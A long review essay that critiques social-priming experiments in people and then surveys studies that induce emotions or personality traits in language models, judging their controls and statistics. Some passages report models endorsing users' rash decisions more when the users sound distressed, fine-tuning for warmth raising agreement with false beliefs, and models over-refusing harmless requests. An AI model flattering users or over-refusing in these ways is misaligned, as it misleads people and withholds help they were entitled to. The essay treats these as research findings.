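Social psychologists first extended priming from words to judgments. In a 1977 experiment, people who had seen words such as "reckless" and "conceited" judged an ambiguous person more negatively. Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, argued that a primed concept can also change what people do. They started from William James's idea that merely thinking about an action makes it more likely. If people use overlapping mental representations to recognize rude behaviour and to behave rudely, then activating the first should also activate the second. In their account, stereotypes can affect behaviour too. The word "bingo" activates the idea of old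 people, which includes slowness, so the person walks more slowly without noticing it or deciding to.

Their first experiment primed a trait directly. Thirty-four students unscrambled sentences containing rude, polite or neutral words, then had to fetch the experimenter, who was talking to someone else. Students primed with rudeness interrupted after 326 seconds on average, compared with 519 for the neutral group and 558 for the politeness group.

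### Slower walking after words about old age

In the best-known experiment, Bargh and colleagues gave 30 students the same kind of sentence task. Half got words linked to old age, such as "Florida", "wrinkle" and "knits", but none about slowness. A confederate with a hidden stopwatch then timed the students over the first 9.75 metres of the corridor as they left. The primed students took 8.28 seconds on average and the others 7.30. A repeat with 30 new students gave 8.20 and 7.23. The effect sizes were about 1.0 and 0.8, but with 15 people per group, the second could plausibly be anything from 0.05 to 1.5.

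Bargh and colleagues also checked whether low mood or awareness of the theme could explain the slower walking. The words did not make a separate group of students sadder, so low mood probably wasn't the cause. Only one of the 19 students they questioned after the task had noticed a connection with old people.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Each student opened an envelope containing the task, so the experimenters didn't know who had been primed. The primed students walked the corridor in 6.27 seconds on average, and the others in 6.39. By a rough calculation from the published averages, these data rule out a slowdown of one second, as in the original, but not a slowdown of half a second or less.

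The original experimenter may have unintentionally given the students cues. According to the 1996 article, he packed the tasks beforehand and picked packets at random, which helped keep him from knowing each student's condition, although Doyen and colleagues write that the article mentions no such precaution. But he went back into the room when the student had finished, and Doyen and colleagues noticed in their own study that a glimpse of the sheet was enough to reveal the condition.

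To test whether experimenters' expectations matter, Doyen and colleagues recruited ten experimenters and tested 50 more students. They spent an hour persuading half of the experimenters that primed students would walk more slowly, and the other half that they would walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was a confederate who behaved as predicted. The experimenters could see who had been primed, and they timed the walks by stopwatch because the researchers had told them the sensors were unreliable.

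| Experimenters expected primed students to be | Timed by | Primed | Not primed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Slower | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Faster | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |
| Faster | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |

Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded it on their stopwatches, although the sensors showed no difference. When experimenters expected slower walking, the sensors showed that the students did walk more slowly. Doyen and colleagues conclude that the words alone are not enough and that the experimenter's behaviour must also encourage the effect. The slowed students also reported walking more slowly than usual, so the effect may not have been unconscious.

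This second experiment is as small as the original, so its positive result needs the same caution. The sensors recorded a significant slowdown only among students tested by one set of experimenters, but the published averages and standard deviations suggest that the size of the slowdown didn't differ significantly between the two sets (P is roughly .12). Students tested by experimenters who expected slowness also walked about 0.7 seconds more slowly than the other students, whether or not they had been primed. Those experimenters may have behaved in a way that slowed everyone they tested, or the five people in each set may have differed in other ways. The evidence that experimenters' expectations biased their stopwatch timings is much stronger than the evidence that those expectations changed how students walked.

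### Professors, hooligans and forty laboratories

In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg asked people to imagine being either a professor or a soccer hooligan. In a trivia test presented as unrelated, those who had imagined being a professor answered 55.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 42.5 percent for those who had imagined being a hooligan. Dijksterhuis and co-workers later ran two unpublished replications, in which the gap was 2 to 3 percentage points. Among men it was 9.3 points in one replication and 7.6 in the other, and among women there was essentially no gap in either.

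In *Registered Replication Report* (2018), O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues organized a much larger test across 40 laboratories in 19 countries, using a protocol that Dijksterhuis helped develop and vetted. Participants spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or hooligan, then answered 30 trivia questions pretested on two other samples. A computer assigned the conditions, so the experimenters didn't know them. Each laboratory registered in advance how many people it would test, and nobody in charge of the project saw any results until all the data were in.

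The main analysis covers the 23 laboratories that tested enough men and women, with 4,493 participants. People who had written about professors scored 0.14 percentage points higher than people who had written about hooligans (95 percent confidence interval −0.71 to 1.00), or 0.04 of a question out of 30. Scores in several of the laboratories had a standard deviation of around 14 points, so even the top of the interval is an effect size of about 0.07. Across all 40 laboratories, the difference was −0.02 points. Only two of the 23 laboratories had a result clearly different from zero, and in both the hooligan group did better. The difference was close to zero for both men and women.

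O'Donnell and colleagues found one hint of an effect. About 63 percent of participants said afterwards that there could be a link between the writing and the trivia. When the researchers left out everyone who suspected a link or thought the writing had affected their score, the professor group was ahead by 2.3 points (0.8 to 3.9). This might be a real effect that appears only in people who don't suspect a link.

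But the exclusions undid the random assignment. Only 29 percent of the professor group and 39 percent of the hooligan group remained, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways. Judging by the figures, excluded participants who had written about hooligans scored about a point higher than those who had written about professors. Perhaps the students who saw through the design were also better at trivia, especially in the hooligan group. With all 40 laboratories included, the advantage for unsuspecting participants shrank to 1.2 points, and its interval included zero.

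### Why the average is still positive

Reviews that pool many priming studies, however, do find an effect on average. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, pooled 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words connected to an action or goal. *On Priming Action*, their summary of that work, puts the average effect size at about 0.33 to 0.35 and describes it as only minimally biased by the tendency to publish positive results. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average of 0.37.

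Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected only close replications, in which researchers followed the original method as exactly as they could. They found 70, covering 49 findings.

| Who ran the replication | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the original authors | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
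| Independent researchers | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

If the true effect were 0.35 everywhere, a replication with 126 people, the median size here, would detect it about half the time, and about 26 of the 49 independent replications should have succeeded. If there were no effect, about one should have succeeded by chance. None did. The independent researchers may have picked findings they already doubted, so the effects they tested could be weaker than those in the rest of the literature. That would explain some of the failures, but probably not an average this close to zero.

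Publication bias can produce a positive average effect even when the true effect is zero. The original studies had a median of 57 participants, and at that size a difference between two groups is significant only if it reaches about 0.53 standard deviations. If many researchers test a prime that does nothing, and journals accept only significant results in the predicted direction, the published effects will average about 0.64. The original effects in Mac Giolla and colleagues' sample averaged 0.72. If six in ten results in a literature arose this way and the rest averaged zero, the overall average would be about 0.38.

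Unpublished failures can't fully explain the published successes, though. Luck alone produces a significant result in the predicted direction only once in 40 attempts, so 351 lucky studies would need about 14,000 attempts. Flexible analysis reduces that number a lot, because a researcher who finds nothing can drop a few unusual participants, try another outcome or test another 20 people. If such choices gave five independent chances of success, one useless prime in eight would appear to work, and about 3,000 attempts would be enough. In practice the chances overlap, because they use much of the same data. Each choice can also be sensible on its own. In the rudeness experiment, 21 of the 34 students never interrupted within the ten minutes allowed, so Bargh and colleagues reanalyzed their data as the percentage who did. Both analyses supported the hypothesis, but a reader of a single paper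 can't tell how many other analyses the researchers could have chosen.

Dai and colleagues applied several statistical corrections for bias and concluded that the effect survives them. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that no correction is perfect, and that how well each one works depends on how common such flexibility was, which nobody knows. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a post on a blog that has long criticized this literature, objects that a significant average doesn't show that a phenomenon is robust. This is right whatever one thinks of the corrections, because an average of 0.37 could come from a few real effects among many false ones, and it doesn't show which are real.

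O'Donnell and colleagues mention a better argument for the professor effect. In 2017 Daniël Lakens examined 18 significant P values from published professor-priming studies. If an effect is real, very small P values should outnumber those just under .05, and he found some evidence of this pattern. But the method examines only the reported P values, so it can't detect problems such as an experimenter knowing which condition each participant was in.

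### Context and hidden moderators

Defenders of social priming reply that its effects are subtle and depend on context. A hooligan meant something different to Dutch students in the 1990s than to students in Colombia 20 years later, so copying a procedure exactly may no longer activate the same idea. They argue that an unmeasured moderator, a variable that changes the size of the effect, was present in the original experiment but not in the replication.

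O'Donnell and colleagues checked several factors that might have influenced the effect. It was close to zero whether laboratories tested people alone or in groups, although Dijksterhuis had suggested that this might matter. It also did not differ detectably between participants who already knew the term "soccer hooligan" (0.62 points) and those who didn't (−0.84). Effects in individual countries ranged from −4 to 4 points, and nearly all were compatible with zero.

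If a hidden moderator, some local condition, switched the effect on and off, results should differ between laboratories by more than chance allows. Results from the 23 laboratories did not detectably differ by more than chance (P = .17), and chance accounted for virtually all the differences among Mac Giolla and colleagues' 52 independent replications. Results from the full set of 40 laboratories varied slightly more than expected (P = .04), but around an average of zero. A moderator could still explain this if every independent team happened to lack the necessary condition. Mac Giolla and colleagues find that implausible across 52 replications, and ask defenders to state in advance when an effect should appear.

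If researchers don't have to specify how a failed replication differed from the original experiment, they can excuse any failure by saying that it was different. Zwaan (2014) describes a researcher who had published large professor-priming effects in a paper that has since been retracted. One of his graduate students ran another variation and found only noise. When others pointed out the discrepancy, he said that her experiment was completely different from his but didn't specify how.

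A related defence is that finding these effects takes skill. This would explain why the original researchers find effects that others don't, but so would flexible data analysis or experimenters who know which result to expect. Mac Giolla and colleagues note that more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare.

### What priming showed about personality

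Even if the effects had replicated, they would have shown little about traits as causes of behavior. Bargh and colleagues write of activating a "trait construct", meaning a person's concept of a trait. Polite students also have a concept of rudeness, so reading "bother" and "intrude" may bring it to mind without making them ruder people.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They showed 41 students, none of them African American, either African American or white faces for a few hundredths of a second, too briefly to notice. They then pretended that the computer had lost the data and that the students would have to repeat a tedious task. Students who had been shown African American faces reacted with more hostility. Scores on two racism questionnaires did not predict how hostile anyone was, which suggests that the hostility came from knowing a stereotype, whatever the students'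 own attitudes were. But with only about 20 students per group, a correlation below about .44 would not have been statistically significant.

In Woodward's terms, a prime is an intervention on how easily an idea comes to mind. To learn about extraversion from it, a researcher would have to show that the idea of extraversion affects behaviour only through the person's extraversion, but according to priming theory the idea leads directly to action. When Fleeson and colleagues openly told students to be bold and talkative, the students' behaviour changed by several points on a seven-point scale. By contrast, slipping the idea of a trait or a group into a word puzzle seems to do little or nothing, so the open instruction probably works because people understand it and decide to follow it.

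### Lessons for other experiments

The failures have more to teach about method, and most of the lessons apply to any attempt to change a trait or a state:

- Preregister the sample size, the exclusions and the main analysis. O'Donnell and colleagues had their analysis code written and tested on simulated data before any real data existed. Of the 27 preregistered replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected, one succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. Preregistration may not deserve all the credit, because whether an original author took part predicted success much better.
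- Keep the experimenter blind to the condition until the last measurement. A computer that assigns and presents the conditions does this better than a packet of papers that someone may glimpse.
- Measure automatically where possible. A person with a stopwatch who knows the hypothesis can produce an effect in the wrong direction, as five of Doyen and colleagues' experimenters did.
- Test enough people for a null result to mean something. Fifteen per group can detect only effects so large that they would be surprising in most of psychology.
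- Vary the materials. Words about old age differ from neutral words in many ways besides their link to slowness, so one list can't establish that the concept matters. Language models raise the same problem, since their answers can depend on how a prompt happens to be worded.
- Have researchers with no stake in the result repeat the experiment in several laboratories. Bargh and colleagues did replicate the walking study themselves, with an almost identical result, and that did not predict what others would find.

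## Experiments that induce emotions or traits in language models

Researchers can give a language model a sad story or a personality inventory thousands of times at little cost. Since 2023 they have adapted many of the experiments designed for people, usually leaving out some of the control conditions. Text placed before a questionnaire reliably changes the model's answers. Whether anything else changes depends on the method, the task and the model.

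### Anxious text before a questionnaire

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave an anxiety questionnaire to twelve language models. Six of the newest at the time answered consistently, with scores comparable to people's, and anxiety-inducing text changed those scores predictably. The text also increased the models' bias on a test of prejudices such as racism and ageism, with more anxious text causing a larger increase. The models are long out of date, and the study matters today mainly because later researchers copied its method. Ziv Ben-Zion and co-workers, including three members of the original team, followed it with *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), which also examines how to lower the scores again.

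The design resembles a human mood induction followed by a questionnaire. A language model continues text to fit what came before, so a frightening passage makes a high rating for "I am jittery" more likely, whether or not the passage has changed anything else. A human study could address this problem with Orne's simulators. The equivalent for a model is an instruction to answer as an anxious person would, without any frightening text, but this study lacks that condition. The bias result is harder to explain this way, because a test of prejudice doesn't ask about anxiety. But frightening text may also make suspicious remarks about strangers a more likely continuation.

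### Emotional sentences before exam questions

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before questions from six standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. They generated the sentences with GPT-4o to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. The main experiments used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

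Adding an emotional sentence before a question hardly changed how many questions the models got right. On school mathematics problems, where the researchers also report results for a fourth model, accuracy without the sentence was between 93.9 and 95.0 percent. Adding one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in three models and by at most 1.8 points in the other. Versions with a paraphrased question lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, so the wording of the problem mattered more than the emotional sentence before it. Effects varied most on a test of social reasoning, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

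Stronger wording ("I am extremely sad") made little further difference on medical exam questions. Four graduate students also wrote their own sentences for 250 of these questions, and Qwen3-14B did about as well with them as with GPT-4o's.

This is close to Velten's procedure, but his control group read neutral facts, while Zhao and colleagues compared the emotional sentences with no sentence at all. Any change could therefore come from having an extra sentence. This hardly matters for the main result, because there is so little change to explain. It matters more for their second experiment, in which they trained a small network to choose the best of the six emotions for each question. The chosen emotions did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five tests. A network choosing among six neutral sentences might have done equally well, because models sometimes change their answers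 after small changes in wording.

The study also has no manipulation check. The sentences express the user's feelings, and a model can detect that a user is frightened without answering like a frightened person. The near-zero effect on accuracy therefore doesn't show what would happen if a model's own answers became fearful.

### Anger in a gambling game

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, checked their emotion induction. They asked a model to imagine and describe a scene that would cause a certain emotion, without naming the emotion. The model then rated the scene's emotion on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. They ran this 40 times per emotion on six small open models. The ratings roughly matched the intended emotions, but two models didn't clearly separate anger from sadness, so the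 researchers left them out of the main experiment.

The remaining four models played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make a profit. Good players gradually move to the second pair. Each model played in three set-ups, which differed in how the model kept track of earlier rounds, with 18 games per condition.

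On average, the induced emotions did not significantly change how well the models played. Ho and colleagues contrast this with a 2008 human study by De Vries and colleagues, in which mood changed how quickly people learned early in the game. Anger did have effects in some combinations of model and set-up. In the simplest set-up, it made the two Qwen models try fewer decks in the first ten rounds (d of about −0.9). It also made one of them settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made GPT-oss-20b settle later.

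With 18 games per condition, a comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 0.95 or more, so the lack of an average effect is weak evidence that emotion doesn't matter. The effects of anger also need caution, because four models in three set-ups give 12 comparisons for each outcome, and a few will look notable by chance. The earlier settling of Qwen2.5-7B (P = .0003) is unlikely to be a chance result.

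In the human version of this experiment, the control group would imagine a neutral scene. Ho and colleagues started the control games without a scene, so the angry games also differed in containing an extra passage written by the model. The check also has a weakness, because the model rated the emotion in a text it had just written, which shows only that the text was angry. It is unclear whether "mood" describes what was induced, since a person's mood usually fades during a long task, while the scene stayed in the model's input throughout the game.

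### Advice for distressed users

The largest effects of emotional text come from a study in which the text expresses the user's own feelings. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users ask six commercial models to approve a rash decision. In one scenario, an office worker with about 500 followers, $75 a month from essays and six months of savings wants to quit and write full time. The users gave the facts in one message, over several messages, or over several messages that also expressed burnout, loneliness and desperation. Across 324 conversations, another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it encouraged the decision, without knowing the condition.

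The average score was 12.2 with one message, 18.6 with several neutral messages and 31.5 with several distressed ones. The difference between the last two is 12.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.1 to 19.7, d = 0.51). The table gives the averages for each model.

| Model | Neutral | Distressed | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 | 0.65 |
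| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 | 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 (not significant) | −0.40 |

The overall d is smaller than the d for any of the five affected models, partly because its divisor includes the large differences between models and partly because Claude Opus 4.8 lowers the average.

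This is the best-controlled of the emotion studies because it included neutral conversations of equal length. The result also held when a second model, from another company, redid the scoring. In the first round of data, technical limits cut off many answers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro or left them blank, which made both models look unaffected by distress. Both showed the effect when the researchers collected those answers again.

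The 12.9 points are still hard to interpret, partly because the score adds up eight items, each worth up to 12.5 points, and one of them is a supportive tone. A model that comforts a desperate user while advising against the plan would score higher than one that only advises against it. Models do adjust their tone to a user's emotions. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* reports that Gemini 3 Pro opened 85 percent of its answers with empathy when simulated patients with a brain aneurysm were anxious about it rupturing, compared with 40 percent when they were anxious about treatment.

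The distressed messages add reasons as well as feelings. A user who says "I can only breathe when I write" has given a reason to leave the office job, so the two conditions don't contain quite the same facts. In the closest human design, an actor consults real advisers with a prepared story. A careful version would include an actor who reveals as much about their life without distress, but Shin and colleagues had no such condition.

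### When the question changes the reading

Several of these studies rely on a model's ratings of its own emotion. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested what such ratings measure in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Another model, playing the user, had 100 ten-turn conversations with each. After every turn, the researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the tested model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy it was "right now". They asked similar questions about interest, focus and impulsiveness.

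For comparison, the researchers built a measure that didn't depend on the model's answers. They instructed each model to answer neutral questions in a happy way and in a sad way, and took the difference between its average activations. This difference is a direction in the model's activations, and a probe gives a happiness score by measuring how far later activations lie along it. When the researchers steered the models along directions like this one, an outside judge could identify, for example, the happier of two responses with a median accuracy of 82 percent.

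Steering also changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs of model and concept. On average, the gap between steering one way and the other was 0.9 to 2.1 points. This is good evidence that the ratings depend partly on these activations. But the researchers compared steering with random pushes of the same size only in the two smallest Llama models. Steering moved the ratings more than any of 20 random pushes did in only four of those models' eight pairs.

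In ordinary conversations without steering, the model's ratings mostly did not track the probe scores. Over ten turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for the same states fell. Even where a rating was clearly related to the probe score of the model's preceding response, that score explained only 2.0 percent of the variance in the rating. The probe score at the start of the model's answer to the rating question explained 13.6 percent.

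The rating question itself shifts the probe score. Martorell and Bianchi compared the score at the start of the model's answer to that question with the score at the same point when the user's real next message came instead. The two differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response, with no mention of feelings, shifted the score just as much. Probe scores correlated at about .50 between consecutive turns without a rating question, but at only .12 between the answer to a question and the start of the next normal response.

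These models process text from left to right, so asking a question doesn't change the earlier activations. It produces new activations, and the rating comes from those. A model could in principle use its earlier activations when it gives a rating, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it did.

The ratings weren't specific either. A rating was more strongly related to its own concept's probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 pairs. The model's ratings of itself were nearly as closely related to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant", so they may largely reflect the tone of the conversation. The four ratings correlated with one another at .23 on average, while the four probe scores before the question correlated at −.10. A psychologist with only the ratings might infer a common cause that the probes don't show.

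The closest human design is experience sampling with a control for the effect of being asked. Martorell and Bianchi included that control, which most of the human mood studies lacked, but they didn't include reversed items. They asked how happy a model was but never how sad, so a general tendency toward high numbers would produce positive correlations among the ratings. Inventories with half their items reversed, like Soto and John's, are designed to cancel the effect of that tendency.

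Their probes come from instructed acting, so they may track expressed emotion rather than anything underlying it. None of the models is as large as the main commercial ones, and the ratings did not become more specific to the matching probe as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

### Persona prompts and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether traits induced by a persona prompt also show in behaviour, using 12 models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human research suggests that an agreeable persona should make a model give in more to a user's opinion. To measure this, the researchers had the model answer a moral dilemma, then asked again after a user disagreed. A persona with strong self-regulation should make a model take fewer risks in a card game, where it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over.

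The analysis is unusual in that it predicts from the scores whether the model had the persona or a default prompt. Each coefficient is the change in the log odds of a persona for each standard deviation of the score. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient was 3.6 to 4.4, depending on how the researchers worded the persona. A coefficient of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, so the questionnaire scores easily distinguished the persona from the default prompt. For giving in to users, the coefficient was between −0.05 and 0.32. When there is only one predictor and its coefficient is small, the coefficient is close to an effect size d, so the persona had at most a modest effect on this behaviour, and only with some wordings. Risk-taking scores didn't predict the self-regulation persona (−0.14 to 0.20).

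The closest human parallel to giving a model a persona is having a person answer a personality inventory in character. A human study of acting would include a sham role as a control, as Jacques-Hamilton and colleagues did by telling people to be modest and quiet. Han and colleagues compared each persona only with default prompts, so they can't separate the effect of agreeableness from the effect of playing any character.

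The choice of behaviour they tested may also explain part of the gap. Agreeable people are considerate, but they don't necessarily abandon their moral judgments when someone objects. In people, too, momentary behaviour varies more within one person than between people, so we would not expect a trait to show clearly in one task. Other behaviour does respond to a persona. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* reports that GPT-4 wrote far more negative messages when instructed to act anxious rather than non-anxious (d = 1.58), and far fewer positive ones (d = −2.93). As in Fleeson and colleagues' similar experiment, there was no neutral condition.

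Han and colleagues also tested whether a model's questionnaire scores predict its behaviour when it has no persona. About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those went in the direction that human research suggests, which is about chance. For the largest Qwen model, the figure was 82 percent.

This part of the study is weaker than it looks because the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations. Within one model, once the analysis allows for the prompt and the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), most of the remaining variation between runs is chance. Relating the questionnaire from one run to the behaviour in another is therefore a bit like relating one person's questionnaire to a stranger's behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), by the same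 group, acknowledges the problem. It compares self-reports and behaviour from the same session and from different sessions, in 11 models and four tasks, and describes the agreement between self-reports and behaviour as selective.

Another possibility is that human questionnaires ask models about the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests this with 300 new items about habits such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The self-reports still didn't match what human raters, model judges or automatic measures found, except on verbosity. Verbosity is also the easiest of these habits to see. Similarly, people and their friends agree more about how sociable the person is than how imaginative. But the study didn't alter the models,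 so it can't show whether changing a model's self-description would change its habits.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering compared

Behaviour can also change while the self-report stays the same. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tried to induce emotions in four models by prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. Their tests, taken from research on human mood, included a multiple-choice question about the model's current emotion and writing tasks in which the model described its feelings, invented a personal memory or finished an ambiguous story. GPT-4o judged which emotion the writing expressed. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, as the percentage of answers that matched the intended emotion.

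| Method | Free text | Multiple choice | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions only | 74.6 | 100 | 4.9 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Steering in all layers | 72.7 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Steering in two middle layers | 74.5 | 98.6 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional sentences | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 |

Four of the five methods produced nearly the same amount of emotion in free text, between 73 and 75 percent, but their multiple-choice scores ranged from 1.7 to 100 percent. Guessing among the eight emotions would score 12.5 percent. Steering in all layers scored below that, so it seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Judging by the multiple-choice scores alone, one would conclude that steering in all layers had failed and prompting had succeeded, though both produced about equally emotional free text. Raising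 the steering strength in all layers from 0.55 to 0.80 increased the match in free text to 92.4 percent but cut fluency from 4.5 to 2.4.

The study resembles a mood induction experiment with several kinds of outcome. Measuring several is a strength, because Westermann and colleagues found that people's behaviour and self-reports respond differently. However, the study compares the altered model with the unaltered one. In a human study, the control group would watch a neutral film. The equivalent here would be a model fine-tuned for equally long on neutral sentences. The researchers had such sentences, because one of their datasets contains each sentence in a neutral and an emotional version.

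### Steering single traits

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for the internal basis of each Big Five trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They wrote pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of someone high on a trait and one of someone low on it. They then used a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction. For each trait, they kept one such feature that also changed the model's writing when they steered with it. These features still distinguished the reactions after a paraphrase changed most of the words.

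The researchers then had the model advise users in realistic situations by choosing between options that showed more or less of the trait. They compared steering with the single feature, steering with the average difference between high and low examples, and prompting with a persona. The table gives the share of valid answers in which the model chose the high-trait option, first when the researchers tried to raise the trait and then when they tried to lower it.

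| Trait | No change | Persona prompt | Average difference | Single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.90 / 0.83 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.57 / 0.21 | 0.30 / 0.14 | 0.66 / 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.10 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

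The most striking figure in the table is misleading. Steering with the average difference seems to raise neuroticism from 0.21 to 0.93, but only 14.1 percent of the answers were still valid. The rest were incoherent, ignored the instructions or contained no recognizable choice. As with dropout in a coaching trial, the score covers only the answers that remain. Counting all answers, the share that validly chose the neurotic option fell from about 20 percent to 13 percent. Steering toward low neuroticism left 28.3 percent of answers valid. When steering used the single features, at least 94 percent of answers stayed valid for every trait.

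Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that the single features work in both directions for all five traits, but the openness feature moved the score by only 0.03 in total, compared with 0.21 for the persona prompt. The prompt also had a larger effect on extraversion, while the feature did much better on neuroticism. The comparison with average-difference steering may be unfair, because the researchers applied that method in the layers where they had found their features, and it might have worked better in other layers.

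This experiment is the most like a drug trial, because the intervention bypasses the text. The equivalent of a placebo group would be steering with an equally strong feature unrelated to personality. Without that control, some of the changes could be ones that steering in any direction would cause.

*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) uses the same model but measures traits from its writing instead of its choices. Human and model judges see pairs of posts and pick the one that shows more of the target trait. This resembles observer reports and avoids relying on the model to rate itself. But the judges answer only about the target trait, so they would not notice if steering also made the model less organized or less friendly. A psychologist would address this by having observers fill in the whole inventory.

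### Changes that nobody aimed at

Steering changed many of the social abilities that Zhang and colleagues tested in their model. Steering toward extraversion improved expressive skill but made the model worse at managing details. Steering toward neuroticism weakened rule-following and the pursuit of goals, but improved creative skill and "capacity for social warmth". They consider these patterns consistent with human research. But with five traits and many abilities, some matches will occur by chance, and most psychologists would not have predicted the link between neuroticism and warmth. Writing down predictions before the test would make the matches more convincing.

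Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that inducing emotions had side effects. Models steered toward joy were worse at resisting false claims in a question and less careful about privacy. Anger made models more toxic but less likely to leak information. Training can have similar side effects. Shin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and co-workers in which fine-tuning a model to be warmer made it agree more with false beliefs, especially when the user expressed emotion.

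Han and colleagues report a similar spillover from their self-regulation persona, which they say reduced self-reported agreeableness and openness. Their analysis doesn't quite show this, because it uses all six trait scores together to predict whether the model had the persona. A negative coefficient for agreeableness therefore means that answers from the persona were less agreeable than default answers with the same scores on the other five traits. The persona most clearly affected conscientiousness. If agreeableness also rose, but by less than it usually does with such a rise in conscientiousness, its coefficient could still be negative. Comparing average trait scores with and without the persona would show whether agreeableness and openness fell.

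The companies that train models also change the models' trait scores. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after further training to follow instructions. The trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less from run to run. The paper reports differences of up to 1.5 standard deviations, but these figures are odds coefficients, like those for the personas. The study had no control group, so to show that learning to follow instructions caused the change, researchers would also need versions trained equally long on unrelated text.

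How long an induced trait lasts depends mostly on the method. Han and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a persona prompt often weakens before a long conversation ends. The effects of fine-tuning carry over to new conversations, though a prompt may still override them. The closest equivalent to a follow-up in a human study would be to retest the fine-tuned model after further training on something else. These experiments also need an untreated model for comparison, because ratings can change over time without any induction. In Martorell and Bianchi's ordinary conversations, they changed significantly between the first and tenth turns in 26 of 32 cases.

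## Which designs and limits apply to language models

Most designs that psychologists use on people have an equivalent for language models. Some work better on a model, because a researcher can copy the model exactly and repeat a test as often as needed. Others work worse, especially precautions that keep participants from guessing what the researcher hopes to find.

| In studies of people | Closest equivalent in a language model | How well it carries over |
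|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Running the same weights with and without the manipulation | Better than in people |
| Placebo or sham treatment | Irrelevant text, steering in an unrelated direction, or training on another trait | Well, but many studies leave it out |
| Follow-up months later | New conversations, or a retest after further training | Well for fine-tuning, hardly at all for prompts |
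| Observer reports | Human or model judges who don't know the condition | Better blinding, but judges have biases |
| Hiding the hypothesis | Reworded inventories and disguised tasks | Worse than in people |
| A sample of persons | Repeated runs, personas or different models | Poorly |
| Practice over weeks | Fine-tuning | Loosely |
| Wanting to change | None | Not at all |

### Identical arms

The two arms of an experiment on a language model can start out identical, whereas random assignment makes groups of people alike only on average. Researchers also can't make a person forget a question before asking it again, but with a model they can prevent carryover between conditions by starting a new conversation each time.

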